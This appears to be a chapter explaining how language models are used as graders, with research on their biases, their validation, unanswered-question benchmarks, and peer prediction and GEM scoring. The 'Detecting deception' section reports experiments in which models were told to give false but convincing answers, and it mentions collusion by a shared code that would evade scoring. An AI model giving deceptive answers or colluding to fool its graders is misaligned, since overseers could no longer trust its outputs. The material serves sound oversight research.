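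Revision can also favour one developer, because an evaluator who reads only one company's outputs before revising the rubric is most likely to add that company's strengths to the criteria. A fairer procedure is to sample outputs from every model, hide the models' names, and revise the rubric until new examples stop changing it. The evaluator then makes no further changes and scores a new set of outputs, since the sample has already influenced the criteria. Models released later may have merits that the sample did not show, so the rubric will eventually need another revision, with a new version number and another round of marking.

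First Proof publishes its solutions and referee reports, so other mathematicians could in principle regrade the June solutions on the October scale. The June reports already cover exposition and citations, which would save some work. But they contain no separate scores for these qualities, and specialists would have to reread many of the 39 solutions to assign them.

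## Language models as graders

Specialists would need weeks to reread 39 research proofs, so evaluators increasingly give such work to a language model. A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model that scores or ranks outputs.

### One grading call

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes the simplest design, in which a single request to the model (a call) produces a score. The prompt contains a fixed instruction and scoring scale, followed by each new question and response. It also specifies a format for the verdict so that a program can extract the score.

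To grade the condolence letter from the hospital, for example, an evaluator could define five scores, attach the letter and ask the model to choose one. The model couldn't check the letter's details about the father unless the evaluator also attached the medical notes. An invented detail might even raise the score by making the letter seem more personal.

An evaluator can add a rubric or some human-graded responses to the prompt. If the evaluator gives the model a reference answer and tells it to compare meanings, the task becomes answer matching, which is easier.

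A grading model's verdict can be a score, a yes or no for each criterion, a choice between two responses or a list of errors. Many evaluators also ask the grading model for its reasons. They should ask for these first, because reasons that come after the verdict can't affect it.

Evaluators often run the grader several times and combine the verdicts by averaging scores or taking a majority vote. For proofs, a common rule is to reject the proof if any run finds an error. If one run catches a particular error 60% of the time, at least one of three runs will catch it 94% of the time. But false alarms also become more likely with more runs. A grader that wrongly finds an error in a sound proof in 10% of runs would reject 57% of sound proofs after eight runs.

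These figures hold only if the runs make independent mistakes. Repeated runs, like multiple referees, are likely to miss the same well-hidden error, so repetition helps less than calculated.

### Order, length and self-preference

In a pairwise comparison, a model grader may favour a response because of its position. Suppose a grader picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If the evaluator always puts model A first, A will appear to lead an equally good model by 70 Elo points.

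The usual correction for position bias is to make each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if the same response wins both times. This turns some verdicts into ties. Randomising the order requires only one comparison per pair and stops position from favouring either response on average, but it leaves individual verdicts as unreliable as before.

Reversing the order of the options on a rating scale changed many models' answers to Jung and colleagues' questionnaires, and a model that grades by choosing from a printed scale could have the same weakness.

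Length bias is an unearned advantage for longer responses. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a project led by the University of Cambridge, measured this bias in 2026. Three models marked 761 undergraduate psychology essays that human examiners had already marked. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, had more varied vocabulary or used more complex sentences. These effects were small but statistically significant, while the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks.

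Evaluators can correct for length with a statistical adjustment like Arena's style control. This is reasonable for the psychology essays, where the examiners saw no extra merit in length, but less so where a longer answer may be better. Evaluators can test more directly whether a grader rewards length by adding uninformative sentences to a response and checking whether its score rises.

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of closely related models. It is hard to measure because a model's outputs may actually be better than its rivals'. Suppose that human experts prefer a model's responses to a rival's in 55% of comparisons, the same model acting as grader prefers them in 65%, and a grader from a third company prefers them in 62%. Seven points of the first grader's ten-point difference from the experts then reflect a preference that both graders share,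 and only three are specific to the first.

Evidence of self-preference in language-model graders is mixed so far. GDPval's automated grader showed a possible sign of it, while Chandak and colleagues saw none in answer matching, where the grader compares each response with a reference answer. The reference answer could explain the difference, since it leaves less to the grader's judgment.

Researchers usually correct for this by choosing a grader from a different developer, as Contreras did, or a panel of graders from several developers. A panel can't remove preferences that all its members share. OpRaise used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their marks were closer to one another's than to the examiners'.

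### Unstable ratings and ties

A model grader may also score the same response differently from one rating to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts, without giving them reference answers. Each grader rated each response ten times on a scale from 1 to 5, and again on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of tokens, was 0.7; at 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

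The team counted how often a rating matched the grader's most frequent rating of the same response. For the best graders, including Qwen2.5 70B, 70% to 80% of ratings matched, compared with 40% to 50% for the worst. Two runs chosen at random would agree less often. For example, if a grader gives a response an 8 in 75% of runs and a 7 in the rest, two runs match 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

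Setting the temperature to 0 makes the ratings more repeatable but does not prevent ties. Each prompt came with two responses, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On the five-point scale, the graders gave both responses the same score in 42.5% to 69% of cases, depending on the grader. Most scores were near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B's scores averaged between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for the responses GPT-4 had rejected. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when a grader has nothing to compare them with.

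The ten-point scale reduced ties to between 23% and 48%, but some of the new distinctions were noise. Llama 3 70B gave GPT-4's preferred response the higher score in 61.2% of pairs, up from 50.1% on the five-point scale, but also gave it the lower score in 11.7%, up from 7.4%. A tie isn't always a mistake, since two responses can be equally good and GPT-4's preference is only another model's judgment.

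The remedy that Girrbach and colleagues propose is to use information that the written rating leaves out. Just before a model writes a rating, each number on the scale has some probability of being the next token. If p(i) is the probability of the rating i, the weighted score on a ten-point scale is

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Suppose a grader gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. At a temperature of 0, it would write "8" for both, but their weighted scores are 8.4 and 7.6. The weighted score also stays the same whenever the evaluator repeats the prompt.

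The team tried two other methods. In the first, they asked the grader whether the response was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the second, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict quality from the grader's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the response.

On tests with pairs of responses, the weighted score and the probability of "yes" matched ordinary ten-point ratings or beat them by up to five percentage points in average accuracy, with ties in the ordinary ratings broken at random. On tests that compared scores with existing ratings, the weighted score did about as well as the ordinary ratings, with correlations near 0.6 for the strong graders. The probability of "yes" did worse because it was usually close to 0 or 1. Probes helped when a model's probabilities didn't reflect quality well, as with Qwen3 14B.

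The weighted score therefore breaks ties with little extra computation and slightly improves accuracy. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Probes need the model's internal activations, which in practice limits them to models with public weights.

### Five methods of building a grader

RAND's study tested whether a more elaborate procedure makes a grader more accurate. Dev and colleagues used four sets of responses that experts had already scored: 235 essays by American school pupils, 596 AI responses to harmful requests, 48 AI-written answers about laboratory biology, and 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA. They compared five methods:

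- The single rubric gives the grader the experts' own rubric in one call.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail before the grading starts.
- The list of items asks about one required element per call and adds up the "yes" answers.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, each with its own weight.
- Prompt optimisation uses software called DSPy to try different prompts on artificial examples and keep the one that works best.

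The error was the average distance between the grader's score and the experts', adjusted for the different scales, so 0 is perfect agreement. On the six-point essay scale, an error of 0.134 would be about two-thirds of a point if the adjustment divides by the scale's five-point width. The table shows GPT-4.1's errors. The team used criteria decomposition only for the essays and harmful requests, and the list of items only for the other two sets.

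| Responses | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Decomposition or list of items | Prompt optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.131 | 0.136 | 0.202 |
| Harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.436 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| Biology answers | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| DNA orders | 0.038 | 0.133 | 0.086 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best on three of the four sets and almost equal to the best on the essays. The differences on the biology answers are well within the margin of error, but those on the harmful requests are far too large to be due to chance. The list of items helped smaller models somewhat on the biology answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, perhaps because it struggled to apply many criteria at once.

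Dev and colleagues suggest that prompt optimisation failed because the software fitted the prompt too closely to the artificial examples. On the DNA orders, four models also had exactly the same error, 0.188, which would happen if the optimised prompt led all four to give every record the same score.

According to RAND's summary, the single rubric reduced the error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Those figures come from comparisons with weaker graders (GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older model trained for grading), so they largely reflect the choice of model. The comparison in the table is a better test of the methods because it uses the same model throughout.

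In a small additional test of people without expertise, three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays and three research assistants graded the biology answers. Their average errors were 0.159 and 0.187 respectively, both higher than GPT-4.1's. After adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage was statistically significant only on the essays. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as these graders.

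A grader can have a small average error and still be unable to tell good work from bad. Suppose that experts give 10% of essays a 2, 25% a 3, 30% a 4, 25% a 5 and 10% a 6. A program that gave every essay a 4 would be off by 0.9 of a grade on average, or 0.18 on RAND's measure. That is not much worse than the assistants' error, but the program couldn't identify the best essays or the pupils who need help.

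### The middling marks of 761 essays

OpRaise found a milder version of this problem in the psychology essays. The essays came from 125 students at three British universities, and examiners had marked them out of 100 in the normal way between 2022 and 2025. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each model, the team tried up to 27 kinds of prompt on a fifth of the essays, then used the best one on all the essays.

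British universities convert marks into five classes, from a first down to a fail. The models chose the same class as the examiners 35% to 65% of the time, depending on the university and the model. The table shows results for the three models combined, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. Weighted kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

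| University | Same class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

*AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the University of Cambridge's May 2026 announcement of the results, offers an explanation for the differences between universities. Cambridge's essays all came from supervised exams and had the narrowest range of marks, while Manchester Metropolitan's were all coursework and had the widest. A narrow range makes it easier to guess the right class, but it usually lowers the rank correlation because the essays are harder to put in order. Cambridge had the highest rank correlation too, so something else must have helped the models there, possibly the exam conditions or the way the examiners marked.

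Every model gave middling marks too often. Essays that examiners had marked at 75 received several points less on average, and those marked at 50 received several points more. Some prompts described the expected distribution of marks and warned against this tendency, but even the best prompts didn't remove it.

Part of the pattern would also appear with two human examiners. Suppose their marks have the same average and spread and correlate at 0.6. If the first examiner puts a group of essays 15 points above the average, the second will put them only nine points above it on average, because the group includes some that the first examiner overrated. This is called regression to the mean, and it doesn't show that the second examiner avoids high marks.

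OpRaise's figures on the spread of marks are better evidence. Two equally bold examiners would have the same spread, but the models' spread was only 0.47 (Gemini at Cambridge) to 0.82 (Claude at Nottingham) times that of the examiners. An examiner who is unsure of an essay's quality can limit the size of possible mistakes by choosing a middling mark, and the models may have learned to do the same. This caution is a problem for students because it makes firsts and fails less likely, regardless of merit.

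The marks were nonetheless highly repeatable. When the models marked 100 of the essays again over five days, at a temperature of 0, Gemini gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Weighted kappa between any two models was above 0.74, much higher than their agreement with the examiners, so a university that checked only for consistency would have overrated all three.

No second examiner marked the same essays independently, so the study can't show exactly how much worse the models are than a human. According to OpRaise, agreement at Cambridge was close to what one would expect between two examiners, but it was lower at the other two universities. OpRaise recommends that each university test a system on its own essays and leave the final mark to a person. A large difference between the AI's mark and the examiner's could still be a good reason to have another person read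 the essay.

A smaller study found a similar pattern in another subject, bioscience. Researchers at Cardiff University and the University of Melbourne had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 undergraduate essays. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans*, ChatGPT tended to give weak essays higher marks than people had, and strong essays lower marks. On one essay, the ChatGPT and human marks differed by 40 points.

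### Checking a proof in pieces

A mistake in a proof has a definite location, so a model grader can quote the faulty passage and an expert can check the objection. An essay's mark combines many qualities, and the difference between a 62 and a 66 can't be traced to a single sentence. Mistakes in proofs can still be hard to find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Google's Gemini Deep Think, which had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was only 50% accurate at grading Olympiad proofs.

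Their method, introduced in May 2026, borrows the structure of a Lean proof but keeps ordinary language. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results used in that module are correct. Finally, another model call reviews the objections, ignores trivial ones such as typing errors, and gives a verdict. The procedure can run several times, and an error found in any run counts against the proof.

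In one attempt at an Olympiad problem, for example, an early part of the proof showed that a set S of numbers could not contain both d and −d. A later part used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader of a long proof may remember the earlier result as stronger than it was, but the rewritten version states the result exactly, next to the argument that uses it.

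A later version of the study tested the method on proofs from First Proof's second batch, using the referees' reports as the standard. The team left out one system whose proofs contained many errors. From the rest, it kept only the proofs that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 13 of which were flawed and contained 24 distinct errors in total.

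In a single run with GPT-5.5, the method found 66% of the 24 errors, and 77% of its objections matched a referee's. An ordinary model grader, which read the whole proof at once, found 54%, and 76% of its objections matched. The difference, about 16 errors against 13, is small enough to be due to chance. Repeated runs raised the share of errors the method found to 71% but hardly helped the ordinary grader, which kept missing the same errors.

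The sample included only three correct proofs, far too few to show how often the method would reject a good one. It also left out proofs on which the referees disagreed, which are probably the hardest to grade. GPT-5.5 was the grader, but it also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which objections matched the list, so it partly evaluated its own grading.

Larger tests support the main result. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. Their method found more of these errors than the ordinary grader and raised fewer objections that matched none of them, although both methods missed about 40% of the errors after eight runs. On 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the new one wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof.

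This seems to conflict with RAND's finding that breaking a rubric into pieces made grading worse. The results may differ because a proof is easier to grade in parts than an essay. A proof is valid exactly when every step is valid, so a grader can check the steps separately without losing anything. An essay can be persuasive despite a weak paragraph, and no fixed set of weights captures how its parts work together.

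For now, the method is more useful for assisting referees than for replacing them. A list of likely errors could save referees much of their time. But a report that lists no errors would not be enough to accept a proof, because the method missed about a third of the errors that the referees had found.

### When two ratings are both reasonable

The tests on essays and proofs used a human judgement as the truth, either an examiner's mark or an error that a referee reported. Validation is then simple, because the evaluator only has to count how often the grader agrees with that judgement. This approach works less well when people could reasonably give an output more than one rating.

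Suppose a human and a model each have to label a comment from an online argument, "You people never learn", as "toxic" or "not toxic". Both would rate either label as reasonable, because the remark could be an insult to a group or mere exasperation. The human gives the writer the benefit of the doubt and chooses "not toxic", while the model defaults to the more cautious label, "toxic". The evaluator records a disagreement, even though the two interpreted the comment in the same way.

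*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this situation rating indeterminacy. It distinguishes two ways of collecting ratings: a forced choice, in which the rater must pick one option, and a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable option. With response sets, the human and the model would both mark "toxic" and "not toxic", and the evaluator would record full agreement.

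Forcing human raters to choose one label can also lead an evaluator to select the worse of two graders. For example, raters might consider 20 of 100 comments clearly toxic and 50 clearly not toxic, and find either label reasonable for the other 30. When forced to choose, they might call those 30 "not toxic".

| Comments | Human raters | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clearly toxic | Toxic | Toxic | Toxic for 10, not toxic for 10 |
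| 50 clearly not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| 30 with two reasonable labels | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |

Grader A interprets the comments exactly as the humans do, but chooses "toxic" when uncertain. Grader B misses half of the clearly toxic comments and rates the 30 uncertain ones as clearly not toxic. On forced choices, A agrees with the humans 70% of the time and B 90%. Correcting for chance doesn't fix this misleading ranking, since Scott's pi is still lower for A (0.34) than for B (0.61).

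Suppose a children's website wants to hide every comment that could reasonably be called toxic. By the humans' standard, it should hide 50 comments. A would hide exactly those 50 and B would hide only ten of them, but an evaluator who trusted the agreement rate would have chosen B.

A different website might want to hide only the clearly toxic comments. A's forced choices would then hide 30 comments too many, and B's would be closer to the goal. But if A reported every reasonable label for each comment, its response sets would separate the 20 clear cases from the 30 uncertain ones, and A could serve either website perfectly.

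### Validating a grader with response sets

When several people rate each comment, the evaluator can calculate the share of raters whose response set includes each label. Suppose that three of ten raters mark only "toxic", four mark only "not toxic" and three mark both. Then 60% of raters consider "toxic" reasonable and 70% consider "not toxic" reasonable. The shares add up to more than 100% because some raters marked both.

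If the three undecided raters would choose "not toxic" when forced to pick one answer, only 30% of the ten raters' answers would be "toxic". A website that hides comments when at least half of raters consider "toxic" reasonable would hide this one if it used the response sets but keep it if it used the forced choices. The 60% can't be recovered from the 30%, because the forced choices would be the same if all ten raters had been certain, with three choosing "toxic" and seven "not toxic".

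Guerdan and colleagues compare a grader with the raters by asking the grader repeatedly, calculating the corresponding shares from its answers, and measuring the squared distance between the two sets of shares. If the grader's shares for the comment are 50% and 80%, and the raters' are 60% and 70%, the distance is (0.5 − 0.6)² + (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.02. The best grader has the smallest average distance over all the comments.

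The team compared this approach with the usual one on 11 rating tasks, using nine commercial language models. Graders selected on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected on response sets. That was the largest gap, so the loss on an ordinary task is probably smaller.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, estimates how often a model that chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. For the fluency of summaries, this ranged from 10% to 53% across models. A forced choice of "not fluent" could therefore mean something quite different from one model than from another.

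In one comparison on that task, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on a measure based on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the team had to simulate the human response sets, using a range of assumptions about how often people find a second label reasonable. When the simulated raters were rarely undecided, the best measures based on forced choices did almost as well as response sets. How much the method helps in practice therefore depends on how often real raters are undecided, which an evaluator can find out only by asking them.

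Guerdan and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem where possible by adding an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and explaining exactly when to use it. Where that isn't practical, they suggest collecting response sets. An evaluator who already has thousands of forced choices can still use them. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to estimate how the two were related, and the resulting selection was almost as good as with complete response sets.

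Marking every reasonable option takes raters more thought, so it may cost more per item. The method also works only for a short list of options, not for marks out of 100 like those on the psychology essays. An evaluator still has to decide whose ratings to collect, because ten teenagers may all consider a comment harmless when ten of their teachers find it plainly toxic.

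## Scoring when no accepted answer exists

To find out how reliable a model grader is, an evaluator needs outputs that people have already judged. Such judgements are hard to get for a question that nobody has answered. FrontierMath: Open Problems avoids this difficulty by using only problems whose solutions a program can check, but most unanswered questions have no such program. For those questions, an evaluator can have models look for mistakes and leave the final decision to people, or score each answer by how well it predicts the answers of others.

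### Five hundred unanswered questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of websites where people ask and answer questions on subjects from mathematics to science fiction. One question asks for the largest possible volume of a polyhedron whose edges have a total length of 1. Others describe parts of a book's plot and ask for its title.

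The team began with about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites. Simple rules kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question. A second model, o4-mini, judged whether the question was clear, objective and solvable in principle, and estimated how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be right and how likely experts were to answer it. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500. Some of these may have stayed unanswered because few experts saw them rather than because they are hard.

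### Validators

Nie and colleagues built validators, procedures in which language models try to rule out wrong answers before a person reads them. This makes sense only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. To test this, they took 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and hid the reference answers from the models. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of the questions correctly, but was right about 65% of the time when it judged other models' answers.

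The gap between 20% and 65% exaggerates the advantage of checking, because if 80% of the answers are wrong, a program that rejects every answer is right 80% of the time. Two more useful measures are how many of the answers a validator accepts are correct and how many correct answers it rejects.

The team's more elaborate validators have three stages. In the first, a model reads the answer, infers what question it would fit and compares that with the real question. The second stage checks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors, and the third checks whether the answer is correct and complete. A stage can include several verdicts, all of which must be positive. The table shows results on the exam questions, where about 13% of the answers were right.

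| Validator | Share of passed answers that were right | Share of right answers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, one simple prompt | 14% | 97% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages, one verdict each | 24% | 42% |
| o3, three stages, three verdicts each | 31% | 34% |
| o3, three stages, five verdicts each | 26% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must approve | 40% | 25% |

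With a simple prompt, o3-mini passed nearly everything, so its approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. The strictest combination passed 40 of the 500 answers, of which 16 were right. Using it would save reviewers a lot of reading, but they would lose the other 49 right answers, three-quarters of the total. The differences between the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance.

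Validators are also a poor way to rank models. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models using six validators of different strengths, four of the models came first at least once.

### Ten solved questions

When the team released UQ in August 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro did best, passing the validator on 75 of the 500 questions (15%). At least one model passed on 144 questions. By late September, experts and some of the people who had originally asked the questions had checked answers to 91 of these. They found correct answers to ten, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited publications that do not exist. The validator missed this because its models did not specialise in searching the web.

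Ten out of 91 is 11%, much lower than the validators achieved on the exam. Part of the reason is that reviewers can show that an answer is wrong more easily than that it is right, so wrong answers were overrepresented among those they had finished checking. But the figure would also be low if right answers were rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are right, and a validator passes 25% of right answers and 5.5% of wrong ones, as the strictest one did on the exam. It will pass five right answers and 54 wrong ones, so only 8% of the answers that reach reviewers will be right.

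Stanford's *About Unsolved Questions*, the project's public leaderboard, still showed ten solved questions in June 2026. GPT-5 had passed the validator on 88 questions (17.6%), more than o3-pro, but had no verified solutions. That zero could mean that all 88 answers were wrong or that nobody has confirmed a correct one. All nine models listed date from 2025. The lack of progress is better evidence of a shortage of reviewers than of a limit on current models' abilities.

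### Predicting what others will answer

A validator has to recognise mistakes, which gets harder as the models it checks improve. Peer prediction avoids this problem by crediting an answer when it improves the prediction of another respondent's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested the method on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduced the idea with a puzzle: how many full turns does a circle of radius 1 make when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle of radius 4, but the obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii. The same problem appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance exam, and the examiners got it wrong.

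People who know that the answer to a puzzle is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, but people who say 3 are much less likely to expect anyone to say 4. Someone who can't solve the puzzle could therefore identify the better mathematicians by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based a scoring rule on this kind of asymmetry in 2004, and called it the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and estimate what share of the others will give each possible answer. The score for an answer is

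ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's estimates. Respondents also earn points for accurate estimates. Suppose that 30% of people answer 4, but the predicted share was only 10%. Each of them earns ln 3 = 1.10. The other 70% answer 3, with a predicted share of 90%, and each of them gets ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25. The answer 4 wins, although most people rejected it, because it is more common than people expected.

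Prelec's rule assumes that respondents want a high score. Their best strategy is then to answer honestly, provided everyone else does. Language models do not normally compete for points, and most of them learned from similar text. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tried several variants of the rule on 871 code-review items judged by four models. Every variant was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote, but the variants' confidence matched their actual accuracy more closely.

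### How peer prediction scores an answer

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, in which respondents don't have to predict anything themselves. In the version that Qiu and colleagues use, a separate language model, called the expert, makes the predictions. It estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target) before and after reading another participant's answer (the source). The source earns

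log p(target given source) − log p(target)

Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2, then raises it to 0.5 after reading the source's answer. The source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the source's answer instead misleads the expert and the probability falls to 0.1, the source loses ln 2 = 0.69. If the expert's estimate doesn't change, the source earns nothing.

Every participant takes a turn as source and as target. The answers in the study were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and included the reasoning, so the probability of any exact text was tiny. This doesn't matter because the score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Before making a prediction, the expert also reads answers to three other questions to help it learn how the target tends to write.

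### Detecting deception

The experiments were mainly about deception. Qiu and colleagues told some models to give false but convincing answers to questions from a set of 37,079 that covered 85 subjects, then checked whether honest answers scored higher. The expert models had 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the participant models had 2 to 27 billion.

An ordinary model grader did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the expert's size, and it tended to work better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert depends more on the source than a capable one, which can work out much of the answer alone, so honest answers help the weak expert more and deceptive ones do it more damage.

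The method was less reliable on individual questions. Across 36 pairings of experts and participants, the honest version of a model outscored its deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions. The effect of model size was also uneven, since the highest figure came from an expert with 7 billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion.

Peer prediction also worked as a training signal. The team first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give false answers, then to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a model grader with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

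A benchmark usually has to detect wrong answers, whether or not they are attempts to deceive. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with correctness for participating models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or grader | Peer prediction | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
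| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better with small models and the grader with large ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations with a simple right-or-wrong label are always low, and that the correlation rises to 0.50 when they average scores and accuracy within each subject. But the correlation varied widely between subjects, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

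They recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. This is sensible, but a method for questions without answers then still needs an answer key to set it up, and the best expert for those tasks may not be the best for an unsolved problem.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under that assumption, no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest, and no other equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody has a reason to change alone) gives higher rewards than honesty.

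Real models have different beliefs, so the second theorem drops this assumption. It instead requires that the participants' and experts' beliefs be drawn independently from one population and not differ too widely, and that both groups be large. Honesty is then approximately the best strategy.

In both theorems, an honest answer reports what the participant believes. A model that believes the small circle makes three turns is honest when it says so. The theorems also don't rule out a shared code. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew this, the participants' answers would predict one another exactly as well as before.

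### Grading reviews with GEM

The peer prediction score, averaged over many questions, estimates the mutual information between two participants' answers, which is how much knowing one answer helps predict the other. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) uses the same quantity to grade reviews of research papers. Its method, GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

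GEM compares a candidate review with another review of the same paper, which serves as the reference. The reference can contain mistakes, as long as it carries some information about the paper. In theory, if one reviewer's reports are just a noisier version of another's, they will not score higher on average, whatever the quality of the references.

The theory rests on the data-processing inequality, which implies that rewriting a text without learning anything new about the reference can't increase its mutual information with the reference. Padding and polishing should therefore not raise the score. But the inequality applies to the true mutual information, and GEM uses a language model's estimate, so the team had to test whether the result holds in practice.

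To compute a GEM score, GPT-4o first rewrites the candidate and reference reviews in a standard style, so that similar phrasing doesn't count as shared information. Llama 3.1 8B then estimates the probability of the reference with and without the candidate, and the score is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A variant called GEM-S includes the paper's abstract in the model's input both times, which removes the credit for merely repeating it.

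The team altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2023 and measured how the scores changed. The table gives the changes in standard deviations, with GPT-4o as an ordinary model grader for comparison.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
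| Replace it with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o reword it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 reword it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The score should fall after the first three changes, which remove information, and should not rise after the last three, which add none. GEM and GEM-S passed all six tests. GPT-4o was much more sensitive to deleted sentences, but it gave higher scores to padded and reworded reviews. It also rated reviews by a model that was given only the abstract higher than reviews by people who had reviewed the whole paper.

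GEM's agreement with human judgement was only moderate. An instructor graded about 180 reviews that students wrote of one another's project proposals. GPT-4o's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the grades, compared with 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, had a correlation of −0.24.

A high GEM score also doesn't necessarily mean a review is perceptive. When Xu and colleagues used GEM to compare models with human reviewers, several large models scored above the human average. The team then removed credit for strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, and the human reviewers came first. The models had probably earned many of their points by thoroughly repeating what was in the papers.

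*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Model graders again agreed best with human ratings but were again open to manipulation, and a new method that compares texts statement by statement was more reliable than GEM. Scores for single items remain noisy. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested how well related methods separate pairs of faithful responses from pairs in which one response was problematic. A randomly chosen faithful pair outscored a randomly chosen problematic one 64% to 77% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

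### When respondents make the same mistake

Peer prediction and GEM both reward an answer for how well it predicts other answers, which is a problem if the other answers are wrong. Suppose that everyone answers honestly, but most models get the circle puzzle wrong and the target's answer is 3. The expert first gives this answer a probability of 0.6. A source that also says 3 raises the probability to 0.9 and scores ln 1.5 = 0.41. A source that gives the correct answer, 4, lowers it to 0.3 and scores ln 0.5 = −0.69.

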